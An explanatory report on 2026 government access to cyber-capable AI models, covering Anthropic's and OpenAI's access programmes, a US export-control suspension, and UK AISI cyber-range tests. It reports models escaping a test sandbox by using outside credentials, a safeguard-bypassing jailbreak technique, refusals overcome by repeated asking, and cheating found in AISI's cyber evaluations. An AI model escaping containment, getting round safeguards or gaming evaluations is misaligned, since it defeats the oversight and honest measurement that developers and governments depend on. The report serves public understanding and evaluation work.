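At first, Glasswing partners worked under confidentiality agreements. Anthropic says the partners asked for these, which is plausible, since few companies want outsiders to know how many flaws their systems have. But a bank might find a flaw in software that other banks also use, and the agreement could stop it from warning them or its banking supervisor. Josh Gottheimer, a member of the US Congress, objected in a letter that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others".

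Anthropic revised the terms in May 2026. Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says partners may now share findings and good practice with security teams at other organisations, regulators and the public. They are still expected to follow responsible disclosure rules, which give the software's owner time to fix it.

The revision permits partners to share, but nothing in the reporting suggests that it requires them to. A financial supervisor may hear about a flaw from one bank and hear nothing from another. A government that is a member doesn't depend on anyone's goodwill to learn about flaws in its own systems, but it still depends on goodwill to learn about flaws in everyone else's.

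### From an invitation list to three tiers

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic began moving Glasswing's members into an expanded Cyber Verification Program, which has three tiers. Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks and checking whether a flaw is real. Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems and allows up to 75 users. Glasswing's members go into Specialized Access, which is for testing systems such as those that run power grids and transfers between banks, and allows up to 25 users.

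The model has changed too. In November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2, which share an underlying model but have different safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). By December, vetted US public bodies could use Mythos 5.2 on a section of Amazon's cloud built for government work.

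Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lets a government team apply for Red Team Access if the team names its leader, gives its approximate size, confirms that someone with authority approves each test, and shows evidence of its skill. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, the top tier, together with the US government, so a foreign agency that applies is asking another state as well as a company for access. An October version of the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) lists grounds for caution, including the applicant's legal environment, the risk that someone could compel the applicant to hand over access, and work done mainly for military, intelligence or police customers.

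Two of the rules limit what a cyber security agency can learn. By default, members may use the model only on their own code and infrastructure, or for independent research that they report to the software's owner. Security work for customers needs separate approval. Anthropic seems to have written this rule for security firms, and it is unclear how it applies to a national agency that wants to check a hospital's network.

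The other rule is that Anthropic normally keeps records of what members do with the model so that it can detect misuse. An agency that scans sensitive code may therefore reveal the code's weaknesses to the company. Anthropic exempts some organisations and plans to let others keep the data in their own cloud storage. India's cyber security agency, CERT-In, has kept its trials small partly because of such worries, according to The Indian Express' *Centre’s key cybersecurity agency secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model*.

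A government can also buy a security product that runs Mythos in the background. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) says that users of such products receive a suggested patch or an alert but cannot give the model instructions. This restriction makes misuse harder, and the agency still gets safer software. But the agency cannot experiment with the model, so it learns little about it.

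### OpenAI's broader approach

OpenAI has admitted more defenders from the start and varied how much each may do. According to OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026), its first scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, follows the principle that "access should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Verified defenders get fewer refusals than ordinary customers. Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access For Cyber With GPT-5.5 And GPT-5.5-Cyber Launch* reports that the safeguards still block malicious work, such as stealing passwords or attacking someone else's systems without permission.

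Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that in April public bodies went through the same vetting as companies. At the end of that month, OpenAI promised to extend the scheme to governments "at every level", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies*. By early June, South Korea's government had agreed to join an OpenAI security partnership that Kyunghyang Shinmun calls GTAC. The initials suggest a government version of Trusted Access for Cyber, but the newspaper does not spell them out.

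OpenAI now runs much of this work under the name Daybreak. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) describes how the company let security vendors build its models into their products in June. It then introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services*. Blue members get general-purpose frontier models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol at the August launch, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. Red is for work closer to a real attack, such as proving that an exploit works.

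Since September OpenAI has approved every verified US government body, from federal departments to tribal governments, for Blue at half the commercial price. They can request Red at full price, according to OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) commits $1 billion worldwide to subsidised access, training and support. StateScoop reports that Anthropic has a much smaller scheme, which offers American state and local governments up to $15 million in credits. Abroad, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* lists ENISA and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland among those with access.

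| Programme | Who is eligible | Model and safeguards | What members may share | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (April to October 2026) | Invited organisations with widely used software or vital services | Mythos Preview, then Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards than the public Fable 5 | From May, findings and good practice, including with regulators | Anthropic, which worked with the US government on expansion |
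| Cyber Verification Program: Defense Access | Security teams, infrastructure operators and individual researchers | Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, for defensive work | Flaws, through coordinated disclosure; work for customers needs separate approval | Anthropic, usually within two days |
| Cyber Verification Program: Red Team Access | Organisations with a proven testing team, including government ones | The same models, also for exploits and authorised attacks | As for Defense Access | Anthropic, with a target of two weeks |
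| Cyber Verification Program: Specialized Access | Former Glasswing members and teams that test critical systems | The same models, also for the most severe techniques | As for Defense Access | Anthropic with the US government, with no target date |
| OpenAI's Daybreak | Verified defenders; every verified US government body qualifies for Blue | Blue: general-purpose models with fewer refusals. Red: specialised models for riskier work | Public agencies have reported flaws to vendors, which then published fixes | OpenAI |

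A government that joins a developer's programme may still have to wait for access to the most advanced capabilities. When OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached its highest level of cyber risk, it first reserved the model's advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers and planned to give Blue members access later, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In November the company offered a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a limited number of Red customers first, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. A town council with Blue access may therefore see new capabilities months after the company's chosen testers do.

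### Flaws in the government's own software

A government that joins learns most about the code it owns. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt note in *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* that Glasswing's partners focus on commercial and open-source software. That effort does not cover software the US federal government built for its own use. Only the government can repair that software, and if it does not scan it, probably no other defender will.

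A member also learns about a flaw on the day the model finds it, while a non-member using the same software may have to wait for a patch or the end of the 90 days.

With some care, an agency can estimate how many flaws both its own reviewers and the model have missed. Suppose the reviewers have found 40 flaws in a program, the model finds 90, and 30 are on both lists. The model has therefore found three quarters of the reviewers' flaws. If it has also found three quarters of all the flaws in the program, the total is about 120. The two lists together contain 100 different flaws, so about 20 remain that an attacker or a later model could find.

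Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method assumes the two searches are independent, which is doubtful here because reviewers and models probably both find the easy flaws first. That would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the agency should treat the 20 as a minimum.

Members learn much less about flaws in software that others own. In May, Anthropic knew of 827 confirmed flaws of estimated high or critical severity that it had not yet reported even to the software's maintainers. Its public descriptions of Glasswing do not mention access to these unreported flaws as a benefit of membership. Partners share information with one another only "to the extent they're able".

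### The model's abilities

An agency that uses a model on real systems gets evidence it could not get from practice exercises. The consulting firm Booz Allen says one of its analysts used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems, with 138 codebases, in 12 days. Reviews of that size had previously taken a larger team several months. An official who sees something similar in her own department no longer has to take the developer's word that the model is useful.

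She still has to be careful about what the result implies for attackers. Her department gave the model its source code, which a foreign hacker may not have, so the result could exaggerate the danger from outside. It could also understate the danger, because most defenders stop once they have confirmed a flaw. They may never learn whether the model could have combined it with others into a full attack, and the remaining safeguards would block some attempts to find out. The number of flaws also depends on how bad the code was.

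A government can measure a model's ability to find software flaws more accurately by testing it on flaws that the government fixed in the past and never made public. Anthropic ran its tests on 1,829 published flaws, and Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of them, against 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Some of those flaws may have appeared in the models' training data. An agency could largely avoid this problem by running the model on old versions of its own software, and it could repeat the test with each new model to see how fast they improve.

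An agency that joins also learns what the work costs. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt say Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* reports that NATO's communications agency has used up to 300 billion tokens a month through OpenAI, and that its head expects to learn about usage and costs so that NATO can compare suppliers. This information is useful for budgeting, but it doesn't show how dangerous the models are.

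### Safeguards, internal models and incidents

Joining a programme does little to help a government judge the safeguards on the public version of a model, because members use a version with looser ones. In November Anthropic said that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 percent fewer cyber security requests than Fable 5.1, and that its safeguards were just as robust. An agency cannot check this claim by using Mythos 5.2, the members' version. It would have to try to get past Fable's safeguards, which any customer can attempt without joining the programme.

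The first Glasswing partners got early notice of one unreleased model, Mythos Preview. But a developer offers members a model only when it is ready to do so, and by then it may be training a better one. The published terms don't require Anthropic or OpenAI to tell members about their other unreleased models.

Members also do not get the developer's logs of misuse and accidents. Under Anthropic's rules, members give such records to the company. The developer also keeps the full test record to itself, except for what it publishes or shows to outside testers.

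That record can contain facts that a member would be unlikely to discover. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain them, and gave them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5, which Glasswing partners used over the summer, used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of the tasks, compared with 3.1 percent for Mythos 5.2. An agency could have scanned code with Mythos 5 for months without seeing this behaviour, because ordinary scanning gives a model little reason to escape.

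## What happened to the governments that sought to join?

South Korea joined Project Glasswing five weeks after its lawmakers demanded that it be included. Nine days later, a US government order seemed to shut it out. By then, Korean officials had permission to use Claude Mythos Preview but had hardly begun using it. The Korean case is unusually easy to follow because ministers and lawmakers argued about it in public. Australia, Canada and several European bodies reportedly got access at about the same time as South Korea.

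### How South Korea got in

On 27 April 2026 Bae Kyung-hoon, South Korea's deputy prime minister and science minister, told reporters that his government was contacting Anthropic about joining its security programme. The next day members of a National Assembly committee pressed his vice minister, Ryu Je-myung, to move faster. One of them, Lee Haemin, complained that Britain had secured access to Mythos while Korea, which aims to be one of the world's top three AI powers, had not. Ryu replied that the ministry was inquiring and was already urging security chiefs across the country to raise their defences, according to The Asia Business Daily's *'Mythos Shock' Requires National Response*.

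Critics at the hearing were only partly right to fear that countries outside Glasswing would face AI-driven attacks unprotected, because when Microsoft repairs Windows, Korean users get the repair too. Korea was more exposed in software that only Koreans use, which American partners had little reason to scan. Dong-A Ilbo reported that people in the security industry worried instead that a country could hardly judge how dangerous Mythos was without access to it.

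Without waiting for the model, the ministry announced security guidelines for company executives and tailored advice for smaller firms on 29 April. KISA, Korea's cyber attack response agency, also tested Claude Opus 4.7, which any customer could buy. In a simulated attack on a Korean company's service, the agency found seven vulnerabilities in a little over ten minutes. Based on the government's assessment of the latest models, Bae had already written in April that prompts alone, without advanced coding, were enough to find flaws and work out how to exploit them.

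So before it joined any programme, the government knew that a model on general sale could quickly find flaws in a working Korean service, but not how much more Mythos could find.

On 11 May Ryu met Michael Sellitto, Anthropic's head of global policy, in Seoul. The foreign ministry, the National Intelligence Service, the financial regulator, the Korean AI Safety Institute and KISA also took part. According to Dong-A Ilbo, the Koreans asked about joining Glasswing and reportedly got no firm answer. They also asked for information that would help them prepare before Anthropic published vulnerabilities. This second request deserved as much attention as the first, because early warning of a flaw in software that Korean hospitals use would help whether or not KISA had the model, and membership does not guarantee such a warning.

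Digital Today described two obstacles. The White House reportedly opposed any expansion of Glasswing, and Korea had no memorandum of understanding with Anthropic. The ministry had wanted one since February but was waiting for Anthropic to open a Seoul office, which was delayed. Kim Myung-joo, head of the Korean AI Safety Institute, pointed out that a memorandum might not be enough, since Japan and Canada had each signed one and were still outside the programme.

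The reasons for the White House's opposition are disputed. The Wall Street Journal reported that officials thought Anthropic lacked the computing capacity to serve more companies. Anthropic answered that "compute is not a constraint" and called its talks with the government collaborative, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026).

In May, Korea's science ministry formally joined a rival programme, OpenAI's Government Trusted Access for Cyber, which offers members models such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, as Kim Min-jeong reports in *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations including Korean firms and government*. From then on, Glasswing's value to Korea depended on what Korea could learn from Mythos that it could not learn from OpenAI's restricted models.

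Anthropic's position had begun to shift by late May, when it said it would extend Glasswing together with the US government and its allies, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *앤트로픽 “미토스, 한 달만에 1만여 건 취약점 찾아내”*. It announced the expansion on 2 June, and South Korea's science ministry confirmed on 3 June that KISA had secured access, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea secures access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI model, Science Ministry says*. Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom were reportedly joining too, but were still settling their terms with Anthropic that day.

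### Why the door opened

All three companies had recently invested in Anthropic, according to Kim Min-jeong. Samsung and SK hynix had joined its latest funding round as "strategic infrastructure partners", and she calls their entry a natural extension of that relationship. The investments may have helped, but Anthropic was also looking for organisations whose failure would harm many people. Samsung and SK hynix make chips that computers around the world depend on, and the third company runs a large phone network. Anthropic did not publish its list of new members, so outsiders cannot check whether it turned away similar companies that had not invested. Nothing suggests that KISA's place depended on the investments.

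The memorandum seems to have mattered little to KISA's admission. Korean officials had expected progress on it only once the Seoul office opened, which they thought would happen in June, so the agency probably joined without one.

US approval mattered more. Anthropic needed it to add members, and this requirement had reportedly delayed the expansion, according to Money Today's *KISA, 앤트로픽 '미토스' 접근권 얻었다* (2026). Bae, whose government had spent a month lobbying Anthropic, said at a press conference on 29 May that he understood the company was in talks with the US government.

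### The US order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day, it gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners.

On 12 June, the US government issued an export-control directive ordering Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both models. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). American customers could legally have kept using the models, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

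In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the ban the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. Export controls can apply inside the country because US rules may treat a foreigner's use of controlled technology there as a "deemed export". The ban therefore covered a Korean engineer in San Francisco as well as an agency in Seoul.

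#### What evidence did Anthropic see?

Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in getting its models back on sale. On the day of the order, the company said that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. It said officials had offered only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards. The technique essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic also said it had reviewed a report that it believed had prompted the order, and a demonstration that turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known.

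Anthropic gave a fuller account eighteen days later in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It attributed the report to researchers at Amazon. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had once written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which the first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic had since run the same tasks on other models, and Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested on the exploit could produce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models.

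If those tests were fair, Amazon's examples gave an attacker nothing he could not get elsewhere. But they do not show the most that someone could do with the technique. An official might reasonably worry that a method that worked on easy flaws would, with more effort, work on hard ones. Anthropic answered that the technique only unblocked requests in a "safety margin", which are probably harmless but which Fable 5 blocks as a precaution, and that no tester had found a universal jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities.

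#### What did the government say?

The Commerce Department did not publish its letter of 12 June. Cho (2026) reports in *美정부, 앤트로픽 AI ‘미토스’ 수출 통제 해제* that the department acted because users could get round Anthropic's safeguards. Washington was tightening its oversight of new models out of concern that military intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries could misuse them.

This concern does not necessarily conflict with Anthropic's evidence, because the company was arguing about what the reported technique had achieved, while the government was arguing about who might use the model and for what. But worry about hostile intelligence agencies does not by itself explain why the ban also covered KISA and Anthropic's own staff. A foreign ministry could not have worked out how serious the problem was from the two sides' public statements.

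#### How access came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, about 100 of them according to SBS's *미 정부, 앤트로픽 AI '미토스' 수출 통제 해제…내일 서비스 재개*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic of "significant progress" in the talks, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

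By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

According to Cho, Lutnick called for further cooperation and reporting. Lutnick also reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Washington can therefore reopen the terms on which foreign members now use the models.

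The United States came out of the dispute with promises of information that Glasswing members do not automatically get. Anthropic agreed to give designated agencies earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, to tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to show them its threat reports before publication. It also offered staff and computing power for government tests. The promises cover safeguards and incidents, which members of a security programme learn little about. The order does not fully explain these promises, because the two sides had worked together on testing for nearly two years. But the government had just switched off the company's best models, which put it in a far stronger position to ask than if it had applied for membership.

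### Did foreign agencies lose Mythos Preview?

On 14 June, Kwon (2026) reported for the Yonhap news agency, in *미토스 수출통제에 한국 '글래스윙' 참여 제동…정부 "파악 중"*, that the order had stalled Korea's new access to Mythos. The report does not distinguish between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, which matters because KISA had joined to use Mythos Preview, and the order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said that its other models would stay available.

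Defense One also treated them as separate models when it reported, a few days after the order, that CISA had access to Mythos Preview. CISA is American, so this does not prove that KISA could still log in. But based on the wording Anthropic published, the order should not have cut off anyone's access to Mythos Preview, and it probably did not.

Korean participation may have stalled. Kwon reports that KISA and the three companies had received access but had not yet made real use of the model. Seo (2026), in *美, 앤트로픽 '미토스5' 외국인 접근 제한…정부 "사실관계 파악 중"*, reports that the science ministry was still asking Anthropic what the restrictions covered. An agency has good reason to wait until it knows whether it is allowed to continue. Membership had evidently brought no advance warning, and Anthropic could hardly have given one because it had to comply on the evening the order arrived.

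It is harder to establish when foreign agencies got Mythos 5. On 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government about access for its wider group of domestic and international partners. The next day it added a note that access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 "is now restored", without specifying whether this included partners abroad. Kyunghyang Shinmun's *앤트로픽 ‘AI 수출통제’ 해제…미·중 AI 경쟁은 더 격화* predicted that Korean members would regain access. At least one foreign body, ENISA, had Mythos 5 by September.

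#### What Korea learned

By mid-June, then, Korea could have learned almost nothing from using Mythos. KISA could still set up a good test by running Mythos Preview on the service in which Opus 4.7 had found seven flaws, with the same tools and budget, and counting the serious flaws that only Mythos found. It could do the same with GPT-5.5-Cyber. The results would indicate what Glasswing membership added to the models Korea could already use. None of the Korean reports from June mentions such a comparison.

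KISA also had an older way to find flaws, including in systems other than its own. In the first half of 2026, the agency and the science ministry ran simulated break-ins on 42 companies' websites and found 147 vulnerabilities, according to *42개 기업 홈페이지서 147개 취약점 나왔다…정부 모의침투 결과 발표* (Kim Ki-chan, 2026). The announcement does not connect the exercise with Mythos. KISA can therefore learn that its country's websites are weak without an invitation from an AI company.

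Openly available models offered governments another way to study AI cyber risk. Kyunghyang Shinmun reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had a reputation for finding vulnerabilities about as well as Mythos. The newspaper does not describe the tests behind this claim. If the claim is roughly right, a government without a place in Glasswing could have studied similar hacking ability on its own machines, where no foreign order could interrupt the work.

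On 15 October Lee Sang-joong, the head of KISA, told a parliamentary audit that the arrival of Mythos in April had shown that AI-driven hacking could become a reality, as Bang (2026) reports in *KISA 원장 "AI 대전환 맞아 새로운 보안 위협 직면"*. He also spoke of AI's use in defence. His point about attacks could be drawn from Anthropic's April announcement. KISA may have learned much more from the model in private, since an agency would not normally publish the vulnerabilities in its own systems.

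Korea did learn from joining how fragile its access was. Ha Jung-woo, until recently the president's senior adviser on AI, wrote after the order that such things could happen again at any time and that the country needed its own abilities for emergencies. He could have seen the risk without Korea joining, but the order made a hypothetical problem one the government had to manage.

### Australia, Canada, Japan and Europe

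Australia followed much the same path as Korea, with less public argument. In the weeks after the April announcement, Anthropic reportedly briefed Australian agencies without giving them the model, and officials warned companies to strengthen their defences. In June the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency that is also responsible for cyber security, welcomed the extension of Glasswing to the government and to Australian companies, according to Information Age. The warnings show that a briefing can be enough to prompt action, but not that Australia could judge for itself how strong the warnings should be.

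Canada's Centre for Cyber Security got access in the same expansion. The minister for AI, Evan Solomon, said it would help the country's defenders "better understand vulnerabilities" and test systems responsibly, according to BetaKit's *Canadian government gains access to Anthropic’s powerful Mythos model*. His statement, made the day Canada got access, describes what the government hoped to learn. BetaKit also quotes Jon Ferguson of the Canadian Internet Registration Authority, who thought Mythos might be more clever marketing than technological revolution. An agency with access to the model can test that suspicion on its own software, and the result would be useful even if Ferguson was right.

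Japan's AI Safety Institute signed an agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, but Japan was still outside Glasswing in May. The Financial Times then listed Japan among the countries in the June expansion. That list named only countries, and Money Today's summary of the foreign coverage mentions companies and institutions in Japan without naming any. Neither report establishes that a Japanese government agency had the model.

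The same caution applies to most of Europe. The newspaper's list included France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Belgium, Sweden and Switzerland, but a country might be listed only because a power company or software supplier there had joined. ENISA is the clearest European case, because the report named it as a member and it was later testing Mythos 5. Its membership does not guarantee that the European Commission's AI Office, or a national agency such as Germany's BSI, will learn what it finds.

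In April, Britain's AI Security Institute was the only body outside the United States with access to Mythos Preview, according to Digital Today. It published its test results, so other governments learned from them too. Korean or Australian officials who read the results that month would have learned more about the model's abilities than from Anthropic's briefings alone, but not which systems in their own countries were at risk.

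| Government | Position in spring 2026 | Access to a Mythos model | What public accounts report about its use |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Asked to join and got no firm answer in May | KISA, from early June | Had hardly begun by mid-June |
| Australia | Reportedly had briefings but no model | The government, as part of the June expansion | Signals Directorate welcomed access; no results in its June statement |
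| Canada | Outside Glasswing despite a memorandum | Centre for Cyber Security, from early June | Minister described its purposes, not results |
| Japan | Outside Glasswing despite an agreement | Companies and institutions, reportedly from June | June reports name no public body |
| EU | Commission without access | ENISA, reportedly from June | ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by September |
| Britain | AI Security Institute already testing | AI Security Institute, from April | Published test results |

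The timing suggests that these governments' own efforts did not determine when they joined. Korea had lobbied publicly and apparently had no memorandum with Anthropic, while Canada had a memorandum that had not led to access. Both joined in the same week, after the company had the US government's approval to expand.

### Uneven access inside the US government

The American government controlled other countries' entry, but many of its own departments could not use the model either. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its systems in autonomous lethal weapons or for the surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", and President Trump then ordered federal agencies to remove its products within six months, according to Nextgov/FCW's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026).

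On 14 April, a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), sent Cabinet departments an email titled "Mythos Model Access". He wrote that officials were working with AI companies and the intelligence agencies on safeguards "before potentially releasing a modified version of the model to agencies". Bloomberg reported that the government was planning to make a version available, but the email gave no date and did not promise access. That Friday, an OMB spokesperson told Nextgov/FCW that the office "is not giving access to anything to agencies".

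Officials also disagreed about how far to trust the company. One told Axios that the government had a duty to evaluate every model, but accused Anthropic of using "fear tactics" to win friends in Washington (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*, 2026). This distrust is a good argument for giving evaluators access, since an official who suspects that a company is exaggerating needs evidence from someone else. Axios reported that by the end of April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get round the supply-chain label and adopt Mythos.

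In early June several departments' technology chiefs were still waiting. Washington Technology's *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (2026) draws on five anonymous sources. One described a "general prohibition" on further dealings with Anthropic and said officials were frustrated that private companies could use models that many agencies could not. Another said nobody had briefed them on Mythos. Much of the anger was directed at the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office that coordinates cyber security policy.

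With little guidance from the White House, the technology chiefs turned to the private sector. Anthropic held briefings for them in early May. Some asked other companies to help them learn about Mythos, report vulnerabilities as quickly as possible and speed up their patching. They could therefore prepare for AI-driven attacks without the model, though much of what they knew about the threat came from companies with products to sell. Without access to Mythos, they could not find out which flaws it would uncover in software their own departments had built.

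One of the five was less critical, saying that the cyber director's office had in some cases lobbied for wider access and that Mythos was "not some magical silver bullet", because an agency would still have to check each flaw and decide what to do about it. That is probably true for a department with few security staff, but one with a strong team had more to lose from the delay.

What the National Security Agency learned about sensitive systems in the spring, while CISA was still waiting for the model, will probably stay secret. So for about two months, the parts of the government that knew most about the model were the least able to tell a hospital or a power company what to repair.

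By December the position of civilian agencies had improved, at least on paper, since those that passed Anthropic's vetting could use Mythos 5.2.

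## What do governments learn by testing the models themselves?

Britain took a different route from South Korea. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) obtained Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, set it practice attacks and measured how far it got. By December, two newer OpenAI models had taken over the hardest practice network the institute had built in every run they completed.

Tests like these provide the best public evidence of what a model can do without its safeguards. But a minister cannot learn from them which hospitals are at risk, and the institute can test the most capable models only if their developers allow it.

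### How the institute tests a model

The simplest tests isolate one skill. In a "capture-the-flag" task, the model must exploit a weakness in a target to retrieve a hidden piece of text, which a computer can check. UK AISI has a suite of 96 narrow tasks, covering skills such as code-breaking and finding flaws in software. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the easiest tasks suit someone with little knowledge of security, such as a data analyst, and the hardest usually require at least ten years' experience. A model normally gets five attempts at each task.

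Automatic scoring saves time. An AISI researcher explains in a talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, that the institute committed early to automated tests partly because it often has a model for only a short period before release.

Success on isolated tasks does not show that a model can carry out a whole attack, where an early mistake can ruin a later step. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model can attack safely while testers measure its progress. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company with about 20 computers. A full attack takes 32 steps, from scouting the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Most models get ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. A full-length run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

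The testers need repeated runs because a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. A model that solves a task one time in five has about a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of failing five attempts in a row, which might lead the testers to conclude wrongly that it cannot do the task. Attackers can also retry, so a model that completes an attack in 30 percent of runs has about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of succeeding at least once in five. This assumes that the runs are independent, but on a real network a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one less likely to succeed.

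AISI tests models with the safeguards off to find out what a thief could do with them. The developer has to arrange this unless the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

Someone also has to check how the model got its result, because a model that reaches the answer by a route the designers didn't intend gets credit for a skill it may not have. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

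### From apprentice tasks to a full takeover

In December 2025 Britain's science department, DSIT, summarised two years of the institute's work. According to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, models' success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from under 9 percent in 2023 to around 50 percent in 2025, when a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time.

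Four months later, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. It completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps across all ten runs, which means the seven unfinished runs averaged about 18. The next-best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

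Mythos Preview failed on another range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, before its skill with industrial equipment was tested. AISI therefore warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

In May the institute reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The model also finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

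Ten runs are too few to establish that going from three successes to six reflects a doubling of ability. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes were split between them by luck, the newer one would still come out at least three ahead about 18 percent of the time. Its success on Cooling Tower is further evidence that it had improved.

The small number of runs also matters for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for which published accounts differ slightly. Yellow reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's own chart, as reproduced by The Decoder, labels the OpenAI model "GPT-5.5-Cyber", the restricted version for vetted defenders. Some figures for "GPT-5.5" may therefore describe the general model and others the restricted one, though nothing confirms this. Chance could also explain a small difference. A model with a 30 percent chance of finishing each run will finish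 exactly three out of ten only about 27 percent of the time, and two or four about 43 percent of the time. Two accounts that differed by one run could both be right, and neither would show that GPT-5.5 was better or worse than the early Mythos Preview.

All of these counts would probably rise with a larger computing budget. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, AISI's study of seven models on two ranges, found no plateau as the budget increased.

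### Zero Energy

The Last Ones could show that a model was dangerous to a badly defended company, but its designers had planted a way in. AISI spent five months with the American security company SpecterOps on Zero Energy, a harder range with no planted route. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete path to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

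Zero Energy simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes three separate systems of Windows accounts, for corporate work, management and research. Administrators have a dedicated workstation, internal traffic is signed or encrypted, and protective software runs on the machines.

The model starts on a computer connected to this network, with no login and no internet access. It has to obtain the hash (a scrambled form) of the chief administrator's password in the research system. Attackers can often use such a hash in place of the password. The testers told the models only the goal.

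AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results for three OpenAI models, all with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut a twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, never succeeded.

| Model | Range | Runs completed successfully | Reported (2026) |
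|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | None of 10 | April |
| Mythos Preview, early version | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | April |
| Mythos Preview, early version | Cooling Tower | None | April |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | May |
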